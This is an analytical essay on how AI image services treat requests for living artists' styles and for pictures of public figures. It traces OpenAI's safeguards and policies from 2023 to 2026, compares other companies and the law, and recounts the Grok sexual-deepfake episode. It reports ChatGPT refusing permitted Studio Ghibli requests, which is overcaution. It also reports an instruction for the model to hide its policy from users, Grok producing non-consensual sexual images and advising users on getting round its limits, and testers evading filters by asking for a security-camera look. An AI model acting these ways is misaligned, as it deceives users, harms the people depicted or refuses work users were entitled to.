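# How image generators should handle requests for living artists' styles and pictures of public figures

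## What the rules say and how an image service applies them

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description. Most people use one inside a chat product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Every company that runs such a product has to decide how to handle requests for living artists' styles and for pictures of well-known people such as politicians and actors. A *living-artist rule* forbids pictures in the style of an artist who is alive. A *public-figure rule* sets out whether and how the product may depict well-known real people.

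Suppose one user asks for a fox reading a newspaper in the style of Axel Scheffler, who illustrated the children's book *The Gruffalo*. Scheffler is alive, and in November 2026 he was "seriously considering" suing AI companies over their use of his illustrations, according to TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is threatening legal action against AI companies*. Another user asks for Kim Jong-un, the North Korean leader, playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii, which is almost exactly a prompt OpenAI used in its own testing. Neither user seems to intend serious harm. The fox could be for a child's bedroom wall, and a newspaper cartoonist could draw Kim without asking anyone's permission.

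Each user's result depends on the *image service*, which is the whole product, including the image model that draws and the chat model, filters and monitors around it. The image model may be able to draw something that the service will never show.

### Why a name works at all

Developers train image models on pictures paired with captions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which describes the model's risks and safeguards at release, says that the pairs for this October 2023 image model came from public and licensed sources. If enough captions put an illustrator's name next to pictures with the same kind of line and colour, the model learns to link the name to that look without anyone programming the style in. Typing the name then pulls the output towards it. *ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli-style images show its creative power* (University of Sydney, 2025) describes such systems as "style engines",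 which is about right. As a small demonstration, OpenAI published two pictures of cats generated from nearly identical prompts, one of which called the cat "Picasso-inspired".

A person's *likeness* is their recognisable appearance, whether photographic or drawn. Captions link names to likenesses just as they link names to styles, and they link descriptions to likenesses too. OpenAI reported that an early version of DALL·E 3 would sometimes draw a real celebrity when the prompt asked only for "a famous pop-star". So a *direct prompt*, which names the person or artist, and an *indirect prompt*, which only describes them, can produce the same picture.

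The model's parameters store the links between names and pictures, and nothing the service does to a user's prompt removes them. This matters most for an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's filters.

### From request to picture

DALL·E 3 is the easiest service to follow because OpenAI described each of its stages and because some of its internal instructions became public.

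The user's message goes first to a chat model, at that time GPT-4, which can answer with a *refusal*, declining the request before any image is made. OpenAI added a refusal specifically for requests in the style of a living artist, so the request for the Scheffler fox should be refused at this step. A *prompt classifier*, a separate model that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable, also reads the conversation and can trigger a refusal. A *blocklist* is a list of names or words that trigger a refusal or a rewrite. OpenAI kept one for living artists and another for public figures. A blocklist is simple to run and easy to update, but one that includes "Axel Scheffler" will still miss "the man who drew the Gruffalo".

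If the request is not blocked, the chat model writes a new prompt and sends it to the image model in place of the user's words. Changing the request in this way is called *prompt rewriting*. OpenAI built this step mainly to improve the pictures, since a vague request gives the image model little to work with, but it is also a convenient place to remove names. In the Kim Jong-un example that OpenAI published, the rewrite replaced his name with "A political leader" and kept the beach, the floral shirt and the ukulele.

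The software developer Willison (2023) posted the instructions that the chat model received in October 2023. When a request named an artist, the model was to replace the name with three adjectives for the style, add a movement or era, and mention the artist's main medium. The Scheffler request might then become a prompt for a fox in a "playful, rounded, textured" style, as a contemporary picture-book illustration in ink and watercolour. If the user asked what had happened, the model was to reply "I can't reference this artist" and not mention the policy.

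These instructions gave users in 2023 a broader rule than the one OpenAI had announced in its system card, dated four days before Willison's post. The card describes refusing requests that involve living artists, whereas the instructions called for a substitution and covered any artist whose last work was less than 100 years old. That included Picasso and Kahlo, both long dead, but not Van Gogh or Klimt. Presumably both the refusal and the substitution were in use, with the chat model sometimes doing one and sometimes the other.

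The image model then draws the prompt it has received. Finally, an *output classifier*, a model that inspects the finished image, can withhold it from the user. This is meant to catch cases like the anonymous "political leader" who still comes out looking like Kim Jong-un. OpenAI built an output classifier to detect public figures, but for artists' styles it listed only the refusal and the blocklist, which both depend on the words of the prompt. If the rewritten prompt happened to produce a very Scheffler-like fox, OpenAI described no check that would have stopped the image from reaching the user.

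Later services have fewer, more capable parts. In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL·E in ChatGPT with 4o image generation, which it built into the chat model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three main safeguards: the chat model can refuse, classifiers can block the prompt, and other controls can block the finished image. Those other controls include what OpenAI calls a safety-focused reasoning monitor, a model that takes in text and pictures and is trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies. Users could now upload pictures, so the service had to check those too.

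OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the current system, which builds on this one. Language models check the request against policy before it reaches the image model. A monitor then checks all the text and any uploaded pictures, and later the finished image. OpenAI no longer lists prompt rewriting as a safeguard, although something like it survives. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the previous release, ChatGPT Images 2.0, describes a "thinking" mode trained to turn a rule-breaking request into a harmless one and draw that instead.

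Judging any of these stages involves both *recall*, the share of rule-breaking cases that a filter catches, and *over-refusal*, which is blocking a request that the service's own policy allows. A company can raise recall by blocking more, but this usually increases over-refusal.

Published figures for either one need careful reading, because most cover every policy area at once. OpenAI broke down its safety results for Images 2.5 under headings such as sexual content, hate and political imagery, but none of the headings is for artists' styles. Fabricated or compromising pictures of real people fall under "Other", together with religious satire and attempts to trick the system into ignoring its rules. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing from a good overall score about how the system handles the Scheffler fox, and only a little more about how it handles Kim Jong-un.

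### OpenAI's two rules since 2023

In October 2023 both rules were strict. OpenAI had given an early version of DALL·E 3 to a small group of users, and from more than 100,000 requests it counted about 3,500 images that contained public figures. Nobody had asked for some of these figures by name. OpenAI responded with refusals, a longer blocklist and the output classifier. It later said it had aimed to prevent all images of public figures. On artists, OpenAI acknowledged "important questions and concerns within the creative community" and added the refusal.

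In March 2025 the two rules parted. OpenAI kept the refusal for living artists, calling this a conservative approach while it learned how the creative community used the tool. For public figures it dropped the general ban and allowed adults, which it said would leave room for educational, historical, satirical and political uses. Some limits stayed:

- The service would try to block photorealistic images of public figures who are minors.
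- It would try to block pictures of anyone that broke OpenAI's other policies, for instance on violence, hateful imagery or erotic content.
- Public figures who did not want the service to depict them could opt out.

So from that month a user could have Kim Jong-un and his ukulele, and still could not have the fox.

Soon after the launch, OpenAI had to clarify what it meant by "artist". It told the press it would continue to block "the style of individual living artists" but permit "broader studio styles", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*. A studio style is one kind of *house style*, a look people associate with a studio, magazine or school rather than one named artist. The living-artist rule does not cover house styles, even when a living person created the look.

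The public-figure rule has since become somewhat more detailed. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025) prohibits users from editing a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent, and from creating pictures to impersonate or harass someone. A user therefore needs consent to upload and alter a photograph of a politician, but can request a picture of the politician in words unless the politician has opted out.

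In both of its 2026 system cards, from April and September, OpenAI again addressed images of real people. It was concerned that greater realism would allow more convincing deepfakes (fake images that pass for real ones), including political and sexual ones. OpenAI's general terms for users, *Usage policies* (2026), took effect in their present form on 20 November. They forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", and separately forbid impersonation, defamation, political campaigning and non-consensual intimate content. A natural reading of these rules allows a cartoon of Kim Jong-un but not a photorealistic image of him that a user passes off as a news photograph.

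It is harder to tell whether the living-artist rule still stands. Neither 2026 system card mentions artists' styles. The usage policies contain no such rule, and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), which summarises the latest changes, does not mention images. The help page for the current product, OpenAI's *Images in ChatGPT*, explains how to edit, sketch and share, and confirms that OpenAI has retired the DALL·E version of ChatGPT, but does not mention artists.

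The lack of any mention of the living-artist rule is weak evidence that OpenAI dropped it. The rule was also missing from the July 2025 guidance, only four months after OpenAI had publicly reaffirmed it. It governs what the service will decline to draw, so it would not necessarily appear in the usage policies, which cover what users may not do. OpenAI also says the safeguards for Images 2.5 rest on the same foundations as those for the previous release.

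OpenAI has also been getting stricter about imitation in text. Hajdari (2026) reported in July that ChatGPT had begun to reject requests to write in the style of famous authors, living or dead. The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) reports that a 15 July audit by the research outlet No Latency found ChatGPT refusing to imitate living authors but still imitating dead ones, and that by 27 July it was also evading requests for Dickens and Hemingway. It seems somewhat unlikely that OpenAI would tighten its practice on prose while quietly dropping the equivalent rule for pictures, though it is possible.

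A report from October 2026 points the other way, or at least shows a gap. *ChatGPT Caught Putting Signatures of Real Cartoonists on AI-Generated Comics* (Landymore, 2026) describes ChatGPT producing cartoons in the style of the *New Yorker* with real artists' names on them. The magazine's look is a house style, which OpenAI permits, but a signature belongs to one person. If users asked only for the magazine's look, a rule that checks requests for artists' names would have found none.

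OpenAI announced the rule in October 2023, reaffirmed it in March 2025, and left it out of the system cards for both of its 2026 image releases. The rule probably still applies in some form.

### What other companies do

Adobe has a stricter written rule, but it governs a marketplace and doesn't settle what Adobe's own image generator, Firefly, will draw for a user. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) applies to people who sell pictures through Adobe Stock, the company's library of licensed images. They may not put the name of an artist or of a real known person in the prompt, title or keywords of an AI-generated picture. The policy also bans phrases such as "inspired by" and "in the tradition of", and it covers living and dead artists alike. Adobe accepts some illustrations with such names as editorial material, but not AI-generated ones,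 so both sample pictures would break the rule.

The closest evidence for Google concerns prose. The Next Web reported that in the No Latency audit, which covered 35 responses from five chatbots, Google's Gemini imitated living authors without any visible caveat. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot complied with caveats about originality, while Perplexity and ChatGPT refused. A chatbot's behaviour can differ from its company's written policy, and a company may well treat pictures differently. Still, the results suggest that the industry had no common standard on imitating living people's work in mid-2026.

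### The law underneath

US copyright protects a particular expression of an idea, not style as such, but an imitation can still infringe if it is "substantially similar" to an existing work, as The Next Web notes. Copyright alone probably would not forbid a fox drawn with Scheffler's sort of line, but it could forbid a recognisable Gruffalo. The pictures that upset him showed the Gruffalo itself, and TechRadar mentions AI versions of the character at Oktoberfest and in Silicon Valley. A living-artist rule would forbid the fox as well, but adopting one is a company's choice and the law does not obviously require it.

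That could change. Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University quoted in The Next Web, points out that nobody could previously imitate an individual creator's style this well and this cheaply. Courts drew the line between style and expression when imitation took skill and time.

A person's likeness has more legal protection than an artist's style. The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name and appearance. Privacy law can protect them against intrusive or intimate pictures. Defamation law can protect them against false claims that damage their reputation, including claims conveyed by a fabricated photograph. These laws vary by country and, in the United States, by state.

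OpenAI's rules of March 2025 thus run opposite to the law. The company refuses to imitate a style, which the law mostly leaves free, and by default it allows depictions of public figures, who have legal claims over their likeness. The service's permission does not protect the user from those claims, which can continue after the person's death. Fortune (2025), reporting on AI videos of Martin Luther King, said that many states let a dead person's estate control commercial use of the likeness for up to 100 years.

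## The case for refusing by name

Because the law mostly doesn't protect style, people who want image services to refuse artists' names, many of them working artists, have to argue from fairness and harm to the artist. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who has worked on several Marvel films, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (2023) that companies were encouraging users to type artists' full names. The Graphic Artists Guild (2023), an American association, asked AI companies to prevent users from copying an artist's distinctive style through text prompts. Both also make larger demands, including a say over training and payment for it.

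OpenAI gave thin reasons for the rule. In 2023 it cited concerns in the creative community, and in 2025 it said it was taking a "conservative approach" while it learned more. Neither reason implies that imitating a living artist is wrong. The reasoning seems to be precautionary. If the refusal is needless, OpenAI can lift it later and users will have missed some pictures, but without the rule an illustrator could lose two years of commissions and never get them back. This is a decent argument for a temporary rule but a weaker one for a permanent rule, and OpenAI did not say what it would need to learn before relaxing the rule.

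### The name calls up work used without consent

In written answers to a senator, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Karla Ortiz* (2023), Ortiz separated two meanings of "style". One covers general approaches such as realism or fantasy art, which she is happy to share. The other is the way one particular person works. Her name means something to an image generator, she argued, only because developers trained it partly on her pictures "without consent, credit, or compensation". Her argument can be set out like this:

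1. An artist's name changes the picture because the developer trained the model on that artist's work.
2. The artist did not agree to this and received nothing for it.
3. A company should not trade on a person's work and name without permission.
4. So the image service should refuse the name.

*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), which describes a tool for protecting artworks against imitation, explains that typing an artist's name into an image generator reproduces their style if they have plenty of labelled work online. This works for well-known artists but fails for many others. To copy a more obscure artist, imitators *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on as few as 20 of the artist's pictures. Refusing names therefore protects famous artists most.

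A more serious objection is that refusing a name neither changes what the model was trained on nor pays the artists, so the company goes on selling picture-book illustrations that benefit from Scheffler's work. Many artists care more about this than about names. When Shan and colleagues surveyed more than a thousand people, mostly professional artists, most were significantly concerned that companies had taken their work without permission or payment. One said they would have "no problem" with the technology if companies asked and paid. Ware (2025), in *Artists should receive retrospective payments for works used to train AI*, reported that organisations representing more than 100,000 visual artists had called for exactly that.

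A blocklist did little to settle artists' objections to DreamUp, the image generator run by the online art community DeviantArt. *Creatives Fight Back* describes how artists could add their names, aliases and named creations to DreamUp's list of blocked phrases. Ortiz and other artists sued DeviantArt anyway, over the training. OpenAI combined its own refusal with a way for artists to opt out of training future models, but critics were still dissatisfied. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's new DALL-E 3 AI image generator* questioned why anyone should have to opt out of a service they never joined. Ortiz made a similar complaint about opt-outs in general, and added that developers cannot practically make a large model forget work it has already learned from.

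Defenders of name refusal can reply that it still prevents the most direct substitution, where a customer gets a "Scheffler" without Scheffler's involvement. That is true, but it is an argument about competition, not consent. If the picture is wrong because of the lack of consent, then a fox drawn with no artist's name in the prompt is wrong too, because it relies on the same training. The consent argument therefore supports licensing or payment better than a living-artist rule. The part of it that does concern names is Ortiz's narrower demand for a right to stop companies from making money from her name.

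### The service competes with the person named

Ortiz compared an image generator with a search engine. Someone who searches for an illustrator finds the illustrator's pictures and contact details, and may hire them. If that person types the same name into a generator instead, they get a similar picture and the fee goes to the AI company.

On the competition argument, someone who requests an artist's style by name is asking for a substitute for that artist's work. The service can supply one in seconds for almost nothing, which no human rival can do, and the artist's own pictures are part of what makes this possible. A company should not knowingly undercut artists in this way, so it should refuse. The Graphic Artists Guild adds that look-alike pictures flood the market and push down prices, and that artists' reputations suffer when people connect them with work they never authorised.

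The Polish fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski is the usual example. Ortiz told the Senate that users had put Rutkowski's name in prompts about 400,000 times by December 2022, across Midjourney, Stability AI and a pornography generator called Unstable Diffusion. The use of his name in a pornography generator is an example of what the Guild means by harm to reputation. The count may be a poor guide to how many commissions Rutkowski lost. Matthew Sag, a law professor who testified at the same hearing, looked through a sample of these prompts and concluded that people mostly typed the name as a shortcut to polished digital art. Few were trying to copy Rutkowski, and presumably few would have hired him.

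Tens of thousands of pictures labelled with Rutkowski's name were crowding his genuine paintings out of internet searches, a harm that Sag (2023) called "very real" in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Sag rejects most of the artists' other claims. He thinks that training on copyrighted work is usually lawful and that nobody owns a style. He still suggested that services could avoid this harm by not allowing living artists' names in prompts. So a person can support the rule without believing that the training was wrong, or even that the pictures look much like the artist's own.

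One objection to refusing by name is that human artists have always imitated each other. Ortiz says she learned from other artists' styles and hopes others will learn from hers. Sag compares Rutkowski's style with that of the English painter William Turner. The artist Nettrice Gaskins, quoted by Creative Commons, called AI imaging "a continuation of creative practices" learned in college computer graphics courses.

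Supporters of name refusal answer that AI imitation differs from ordinary artistic influence in its scale, its speed and its use of the artist's name. In *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need in the age of AI* (2026), Adobe accepts that artists have always influenced one another, but argues that anyone can now mass-produce imitations of one person's style with a single prompt. Ortiz points out that imitating an artist well enough to fool people is a rare and difficult skill, and that doing it for profit or fraud may be forgery.

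The point about scale is convincing. People could tolerate imitation when it took years to learn and days to carry out, because few imitators could take much work from a living artist. The comparison with forgery is weaker because, unlike a forger, a parent who prints a fox for a bedroom wall deceives nobody. The case doesn't depend on Ortiz's long argument that models do not learn as humans do, since Scheffler would have the same complaint if a human illustrator could turn out a thousand foxes in his style an hour.

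One can accept all this and still leave the tool unrestricted. Adobe wants the law to target impersonators instead, and Fortune (2023) covered its early proposal for a Federal Anti-Impersonation Right Act. The current version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATOR Act* (2026), is a bill that three members introduced in June. It would let artists sue people who knowingly sell or publicly distribute AI-made imitations of their style. The provider of a general-purpose image generator would be liable only if it had deliberately set the system up to imitate a particular artist and advertised that ability. Under this approach, a service could draw the Scheffler fox, and Scheffler could sue someone who sold prints of it. Supporters of refusal can fairly reply that lawsuits are slow and expensive, and that the artist has to find the seller first.

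The emphasis on competition also helps answer the objection that the line between living and dead artists is arbitrary, since a style is no less personal the day after its creator dies. Supporters reply that only living artists lose commissions or have to answer a client who has seen an ugly picture with their name attached. That addresses concerns about competition but not about consent, since dead artists didn't agree to the training either. The CREATOR Act would set a different limit. Its right would last for the artist's life plus ten years, and heirs or other owners could renew it in five-year steps up to 50 years after the death. This protects the value of an estate, and a company that cared about estates would have to extend its rule beyond living artists.

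### A name is an easy trigger to recognise

Refusing by name is also practical. Users know when they have typed an artist's name, so they can understand why the service refused. The company can use a blocklist, and nobody has to decide whether a generated fox looks too much like one of Scheffler's. Any rule needs a trigger, and a name is cheap to check and fairly predictable.

Sag proposed that the US Copyright Office or another agency keep a register of artists who do not want their names used as style prompts. This would make refusing by name even more predictable, since companies would have less guessing to do. Artists who enjoy being imitated could stay off the register.

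Critics reply that a name is a poor proxy for harm. A strict rule would refuse Scheffler if he wanted to try out his own style, and a teacher who wanted to show a class how two illustrators differ. It would also miss indirect prompts and handle house styles poorly. When ChatGPT users were making Studio Ghibli pictures in 2025, Futurism pointed out that the director Hayao Miyazaki pioneered that look and is still alive. New York Cartoons' *One-Click Cartooning* (2025), a cartoonist's newsletter, complains about a generator built to make *New Yorker* cartoons. Its users would not need to name a cartoonist. The newsletter's concern is that clients will decide "close enough" will do, which a name check would not prevent.

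Supporters can answer that the alternative, judging resemblance case by case, would be slower and less consistent. Under the CREATOR Act, naming an artist in a prompt would count as evidence of intent, but a court would also have to find that the picture reproduced the artist's distinctive characteristics and was likely to mislead viewers or affect the artist's market. An image service would have only seconds to decide a question that can take a court months.

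Names are a clear trigger for refusals, which is a good reason to prefer them to other triggers. But clarity doesn't justify having a rule in the first place, since a rule against every prompt containing the word "fox" would be just as clear. The clarity matters only to someone who already thinks that imitating living artists does enough harm to warrant a rule.

### Refusing every picture of a public figure

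For real people the practical argument does most of the work. When OpenAI tried to block all public figures in 2023, it cited misinformation and "ethical questions around consent and misrepresentation". The case for a total ban runs roughly as follows:

1. Some pictures of public figures do serious harm, such as a fake photograph of a candidate released just before an election.
2. The harm often depends on the caption and on where someone posts the picture, which the image service cannot see.
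3. A service that judges each request separately will therefore make mistakes.
4. Wrongly allowing a picture can do much more damage than wrongly refusing one.
5. So the service should refuse them all.

OpenAI had some evidence that these judgements are difficult. It notes in its system card that context and distribution greatly affect how risky a misleading picture is. Outside testers found that when a plain request for a picture of an invented event was refused or gave an unconvincing result, they could get a convincing one by asking for a particular look, such as grainy security-camera footage. A ban on named people avoids some of these judgements. With all its safeguards in place, DALL·E 3 produced no pictures of public figures in a test of 500 computer-written prompts that asked for them.

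Most pictures of public figures are harmless and some are valuable, but a total ban treats a newspaper cartoonist who wants a picture of Kim Jong-un with a ukulele the same way as someone faking a news photograph. OpenAI evidently came to see this as too serious a drawback, since it dropped the ban in 2025. A ban has some justification for photorealistic pictures, because the cartoonist can still draw by hand, while the victim of a fake photograph cannot recall it once it has spread. That justification is very weak for cartoons, which few people would mistake for evidence.

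### Accepting one rule without the other

Someone who believes the argument about competition can accept the living-artist rule and still reject a ban on pictures of public figures. If imitation itself harms the artist, every picture that successfully follows "in the style of Axel Scheffler" adds to the harm. A picture of Kim Jong-un harms him, or deceives the public, only if it has the wrong content or someone passes it off as real. An artist's name in a request is therefore much better evidence of a problem than a public figure's name. Refusing artists' names also restricts users less, because someone who wants a friendly fox in ink and watercolour can ask for one without mentioning Scheffler, while someone who wants to satirise Kim has to depict him.

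The opposite combination, allowing artists' styles but refusing pictures of public figures, makes sense for someone who thinks that styles belong to everyone and faces do not. Sag wants a national law to protect a person's appearance and voice, but calls it absurd to suggest that Rutkowski has a copyright interest in his way of painting dragons. The harm from imitating a style is mostly commercial, while a fake photograph can hurt someone who has nothing to sell. Congress has also moved further on likeness. The NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses, but not artistic styles, against unauthorised digital replicas, advanced unanimously from the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). But replicas made without consent are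 a much narrower category than pictures of public figures, so someone who wants image services to refuse all such pictures still has to explain why cartoons should be included.

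## The case for allowing by default and refusing harmful uses

Until March 2025, ChatGPT was generally not supposed to draw adult public figures such as Kim Jong-un. The release of 4o image generation that month ended this ban, and Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, called the new policy "much more permissive" than DALL·E's. Defenders of the change can accept that some pictures of public figures do serious harm. They think a service should draw what people ask for by default and refuse particular harmful uses, whoever is in the picture.

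### What OpenAI changed and why

OpenAI replaced the ban with the safeguards it already used when someone uploaded a photograph of a person to edit. Its decisions therefore depended much less on whether the person was famous and more on what the picture showed them doing. The service would try to block erotic pictures, with extra safeguards against sexual deepfakes. It generally allowed violence in artistic or fictional scenes, but would try to prevent graphic photorealistic violence in some contexts. Users could ask for hateful symbols for critical, educational or neutral purposes, but not for extremist propaganda. They could therefore request a picture of Kim playing the ukulele or appearing in a war comic, but not in a sex scene. The only public figures for whom OpenAI still tried to block all photorealistic pictures were those under 18.

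The system card briefly mentioned satire, education, history and politics. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, gave a fuller explanation that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). She described a move away from blanket refusals towards "a more precise approach focused on preventing real-world harm".

To ban pictures of public figures, a company has to decide who counts as one. Jang wrote that OpenAI did not want to judge who was "important enough", so it let anyone its models could depict opt out instead. She also argued that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, a point that Willison (2025) said resonated with him. Jang's claim can't be quite right as stated, because OpenAI still decides what people may create when it judges which pictures are too sexual, too violent or too hateful. It works better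 as a reason to make fewer such decisions.

Jang also thought that companies misjudge what users lose when a model refuses. Her colleagues would catch themselves asking whether anyone really needed better memes when the same memes could hurt people. She considered this an unfair comparison because it sets small everyday benefits against an imagined worst case, which nearly always seems more important. The benefits are also hard to see, because nobody reports the jokes they weren't able to make. This is a good reason not to ignore the benefits, but it isn't evidence of how large they are.

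Finally, Jang credited "more precise technical levers", so her case depends on having them. A company whose filters can tell a satirical picture from a sexual one has little reason to ban both, but a company without such filters can't really take the precise approach.

The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested that OpenAI may have had other motives. Elon Musk's xAI was offering a chatbot, Grok 3, with almost no restrictions on pictures, and AI companies were under political pressure in the United States to be "less woke". Jang expected some people to read the change as OpenAI lowering its safety standards, and said this would not do justice to the team's work. Competition probably played a part, but her arguments could still be sound.

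### Why depiction matters for free expression

Satire is the clearest case for allowing pictures of public figures by default. A cartoon of a politician has to look like the politician, and it is often worth drawing because the politician would object to it. If a company blocks all such pictures in advance, the people it protects include those with the most power and the most to be mocked for. Teachers also need recognizable likenesses, for example to show two presidents arguing over a treaty.

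A refusal does not silence people completely, because they can still draw by hand, but most cannot draw a recognisable Kim Jong-un. Image generators gave them an ability that only skilled cartoonists had before, and a ban takes it away without affecting the cartoonists.

Free-speech guarantees such as the US First Amendment restrict governments, so a private company may legally refuse any image request. The free-expression argument has to be that when a few companies supply most people's pictures, their refusals have some of the same effects as a government's and need a similarly good reason. This argument is weaker when users can easily switch to another generator, as those who wanted fewer restrictions could in March 2025 by using Grok.

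The argument also doesn't justify every picture of a public figure. A fake sex scene adds nothing to a criticism of someone's trade policy. Supporters of the argument can therefore accept limits on some uses while rejecting a rule against depicting public figures.

### Extending the argument to style

Artistic styles spread by imitation. A school of painting is a group of artists whose styles are somewhat alike, usually because some learned from the others. Pastiche deliberately imitates a recognisable style as a joke or tribute, and fan art has to look like the thing the fan loves. Sag, who thinks nobody owns a style, would keep all of this imitation legal.

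OpenAI accepted the argument for studio styles. The Decoder reports that the company kept them available so that people could make creative fan work. Users made many Studio Ghibli-style pictures and a viral *Lord of the Rings* trailer in the same style. ChatGPT sometimes refused Ghibli requests anyway, citing copyright, apparently against OpenAI's intentions.

This reason seems to apply to individual artists as well as studios. A child who loves *The Gruffalo* wants Scheffler's style for the same reason that a Ghibli fan wants Ghibli's. Replacing Scheffler's name with "playful, rounded, textured" may still produce a nice fox, but it would ruin a pastiche, which only works if people recognise whose style it imitates. Jang's post does not discuss artists' styles, so it does not explain why OpenAI was unwilling to judge who is an important public figure but willing to keep refusing living artists'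 styles.

Under a rule about uses, the service would draw the Scheffler fox but refuse to add a forged signature, closely copy an existing illustration or help someone pass the picture off as Scheffler's own. The rule would have allowed ChatGPT's *New Yorker*-style cartoons but not the real cartoonists' names on them. The CREATOR Act is built on a similar idea.

Still, free expression is a weaker argument for allowing imitations of an artist's style than for allowing pictures of public figures. Few people who request a fox in Scheffler's style are commenting on Scheffler. If the harm is that illustrators lose commissions to cheap substitutes, an affectionate imitation can do as much harm as a cynical one.

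### Leaving harm to the law

A more radical position is that the tool should restrict very little and the law should deal with what people publish. A pencil manufacturer doesn't inspect its customers' drawings. If someone uses a picture to defame, harass or defraud another person, the victim can sue or the state can prosecute.

Supporters of the radical position agree with supporters of a total ban that an image service can't see the caption or where a picture will end up. But they conclude that a court should decide, not that the service should refuse everything, because a court can see the caption, hear both sides and apply rules that elected legislators made. Courts also act only against people who did something wrong, whereas a filter restricts everybody.

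xAI's Grok came closer to this than any other large service. A statement in January 2026, quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), described Grok's operating principle as "to obey the laws of any given country or state". Grok was never entirely unrestricted, since its terms banned some content and it was supposed to refuse anything illegal. But xAI marketed a "spicy mode" for racier material, and its safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

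### What happened with Grok

In late December 2025, Grok gained a feature for altering pictures. Because Grok was built into X, Musk's social network, a user could find a stranger's photograph there, ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and have the result appear publicly in reply. Many users did this, mostly to women and girls. Computer Weekly reported on a study by the research group AI Forensics of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those images showed people who presented as women.

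The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at about 3 million sexualised images within days, including 23,000 that showed children, as cited in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). A narrower figure from the same group and the *New York Times* was at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* confirms that celebrities and politicians were among the victims, but all of these figures combine famous and unknown people without showing how many were famous.

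Governments reacted quickly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok for between five days and three weeks. On 26 January the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Musk called British moves against the service "any excuse for censorship", according to Crowell's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*, and posted a picture of the prime minister, Keir Starmer, in a bikini.

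X first limited Grok's picture replies to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced measures to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing, but only, as Crowell notes, "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". This applies the radical position quite literally, since the company restricts its tool in each country only as far as the law requires. The measures also had gaps, as people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate pictures of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January, according to Taylor Wessing.

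Later reports suggest that the problem shrank but did not end. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described sexual deepfakes still available on the service. In October The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) relayed a Reuters finding that Grok would make sexualised pictures even when users told it the subjects had not consented. It did not say when those tests took place. In November X said it had tightened Grok's protections to refuse all requests for explicit pictures of children or real people, according to Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026).

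### The cases so far

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, narrows the case to X's duties on illegal content and makes no finding yet. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The European investigation was also undecided when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December. But Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

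On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns both xAI and X. According to The Record, they allege that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users and misled the public about Grok's safety. They also say that Grok can still produce such pictures and advises users on how to get round its limits. Oregon further claims that offering a tool with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). This claim matters for the radical position. The courts have not yet ruled on any of these allegations.

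X blames the users. In a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré, it said that people who tried to make sexual images of children had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get past its safeguards, and that the authorities should prosecute them. In July, xAI itself sued one such user.

### Why the law was not enough

The Grok episode counts heavily against leaving everything to the law, at least for sexual pictures. Users made millions of images in days, but Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding almost eleven months after opening its case. X was also slow to remove images. The Record reports that almost 30% of the images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found were still on X a week or more after being flagged.

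A company that wants the police to deal with its users has to at least help the police identify them. xAI sends reports of suspected child abuse images to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but according to Harrison Dupré, the center says more than 90% of the reports lack the information needed to be useful.

British law had the same gap that the radical position would leave. The Online Safety Act imposes duties on services where users share content, so Ofcom could investigate X as a social network. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom concluded on 3 February that xAI, which made the tool, was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation.

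A supporter of the radical position could object that Grok was not a fair test, because the theory separates making a picture from publishing it, and Grok did both when it posted its pictures on X. Perhaps the law should have treated X as the publisher and held it liable. That is reasonable, but a company liable for every sexual fake it posted would soon refuse to make them and end up with rules like OpenAI's.

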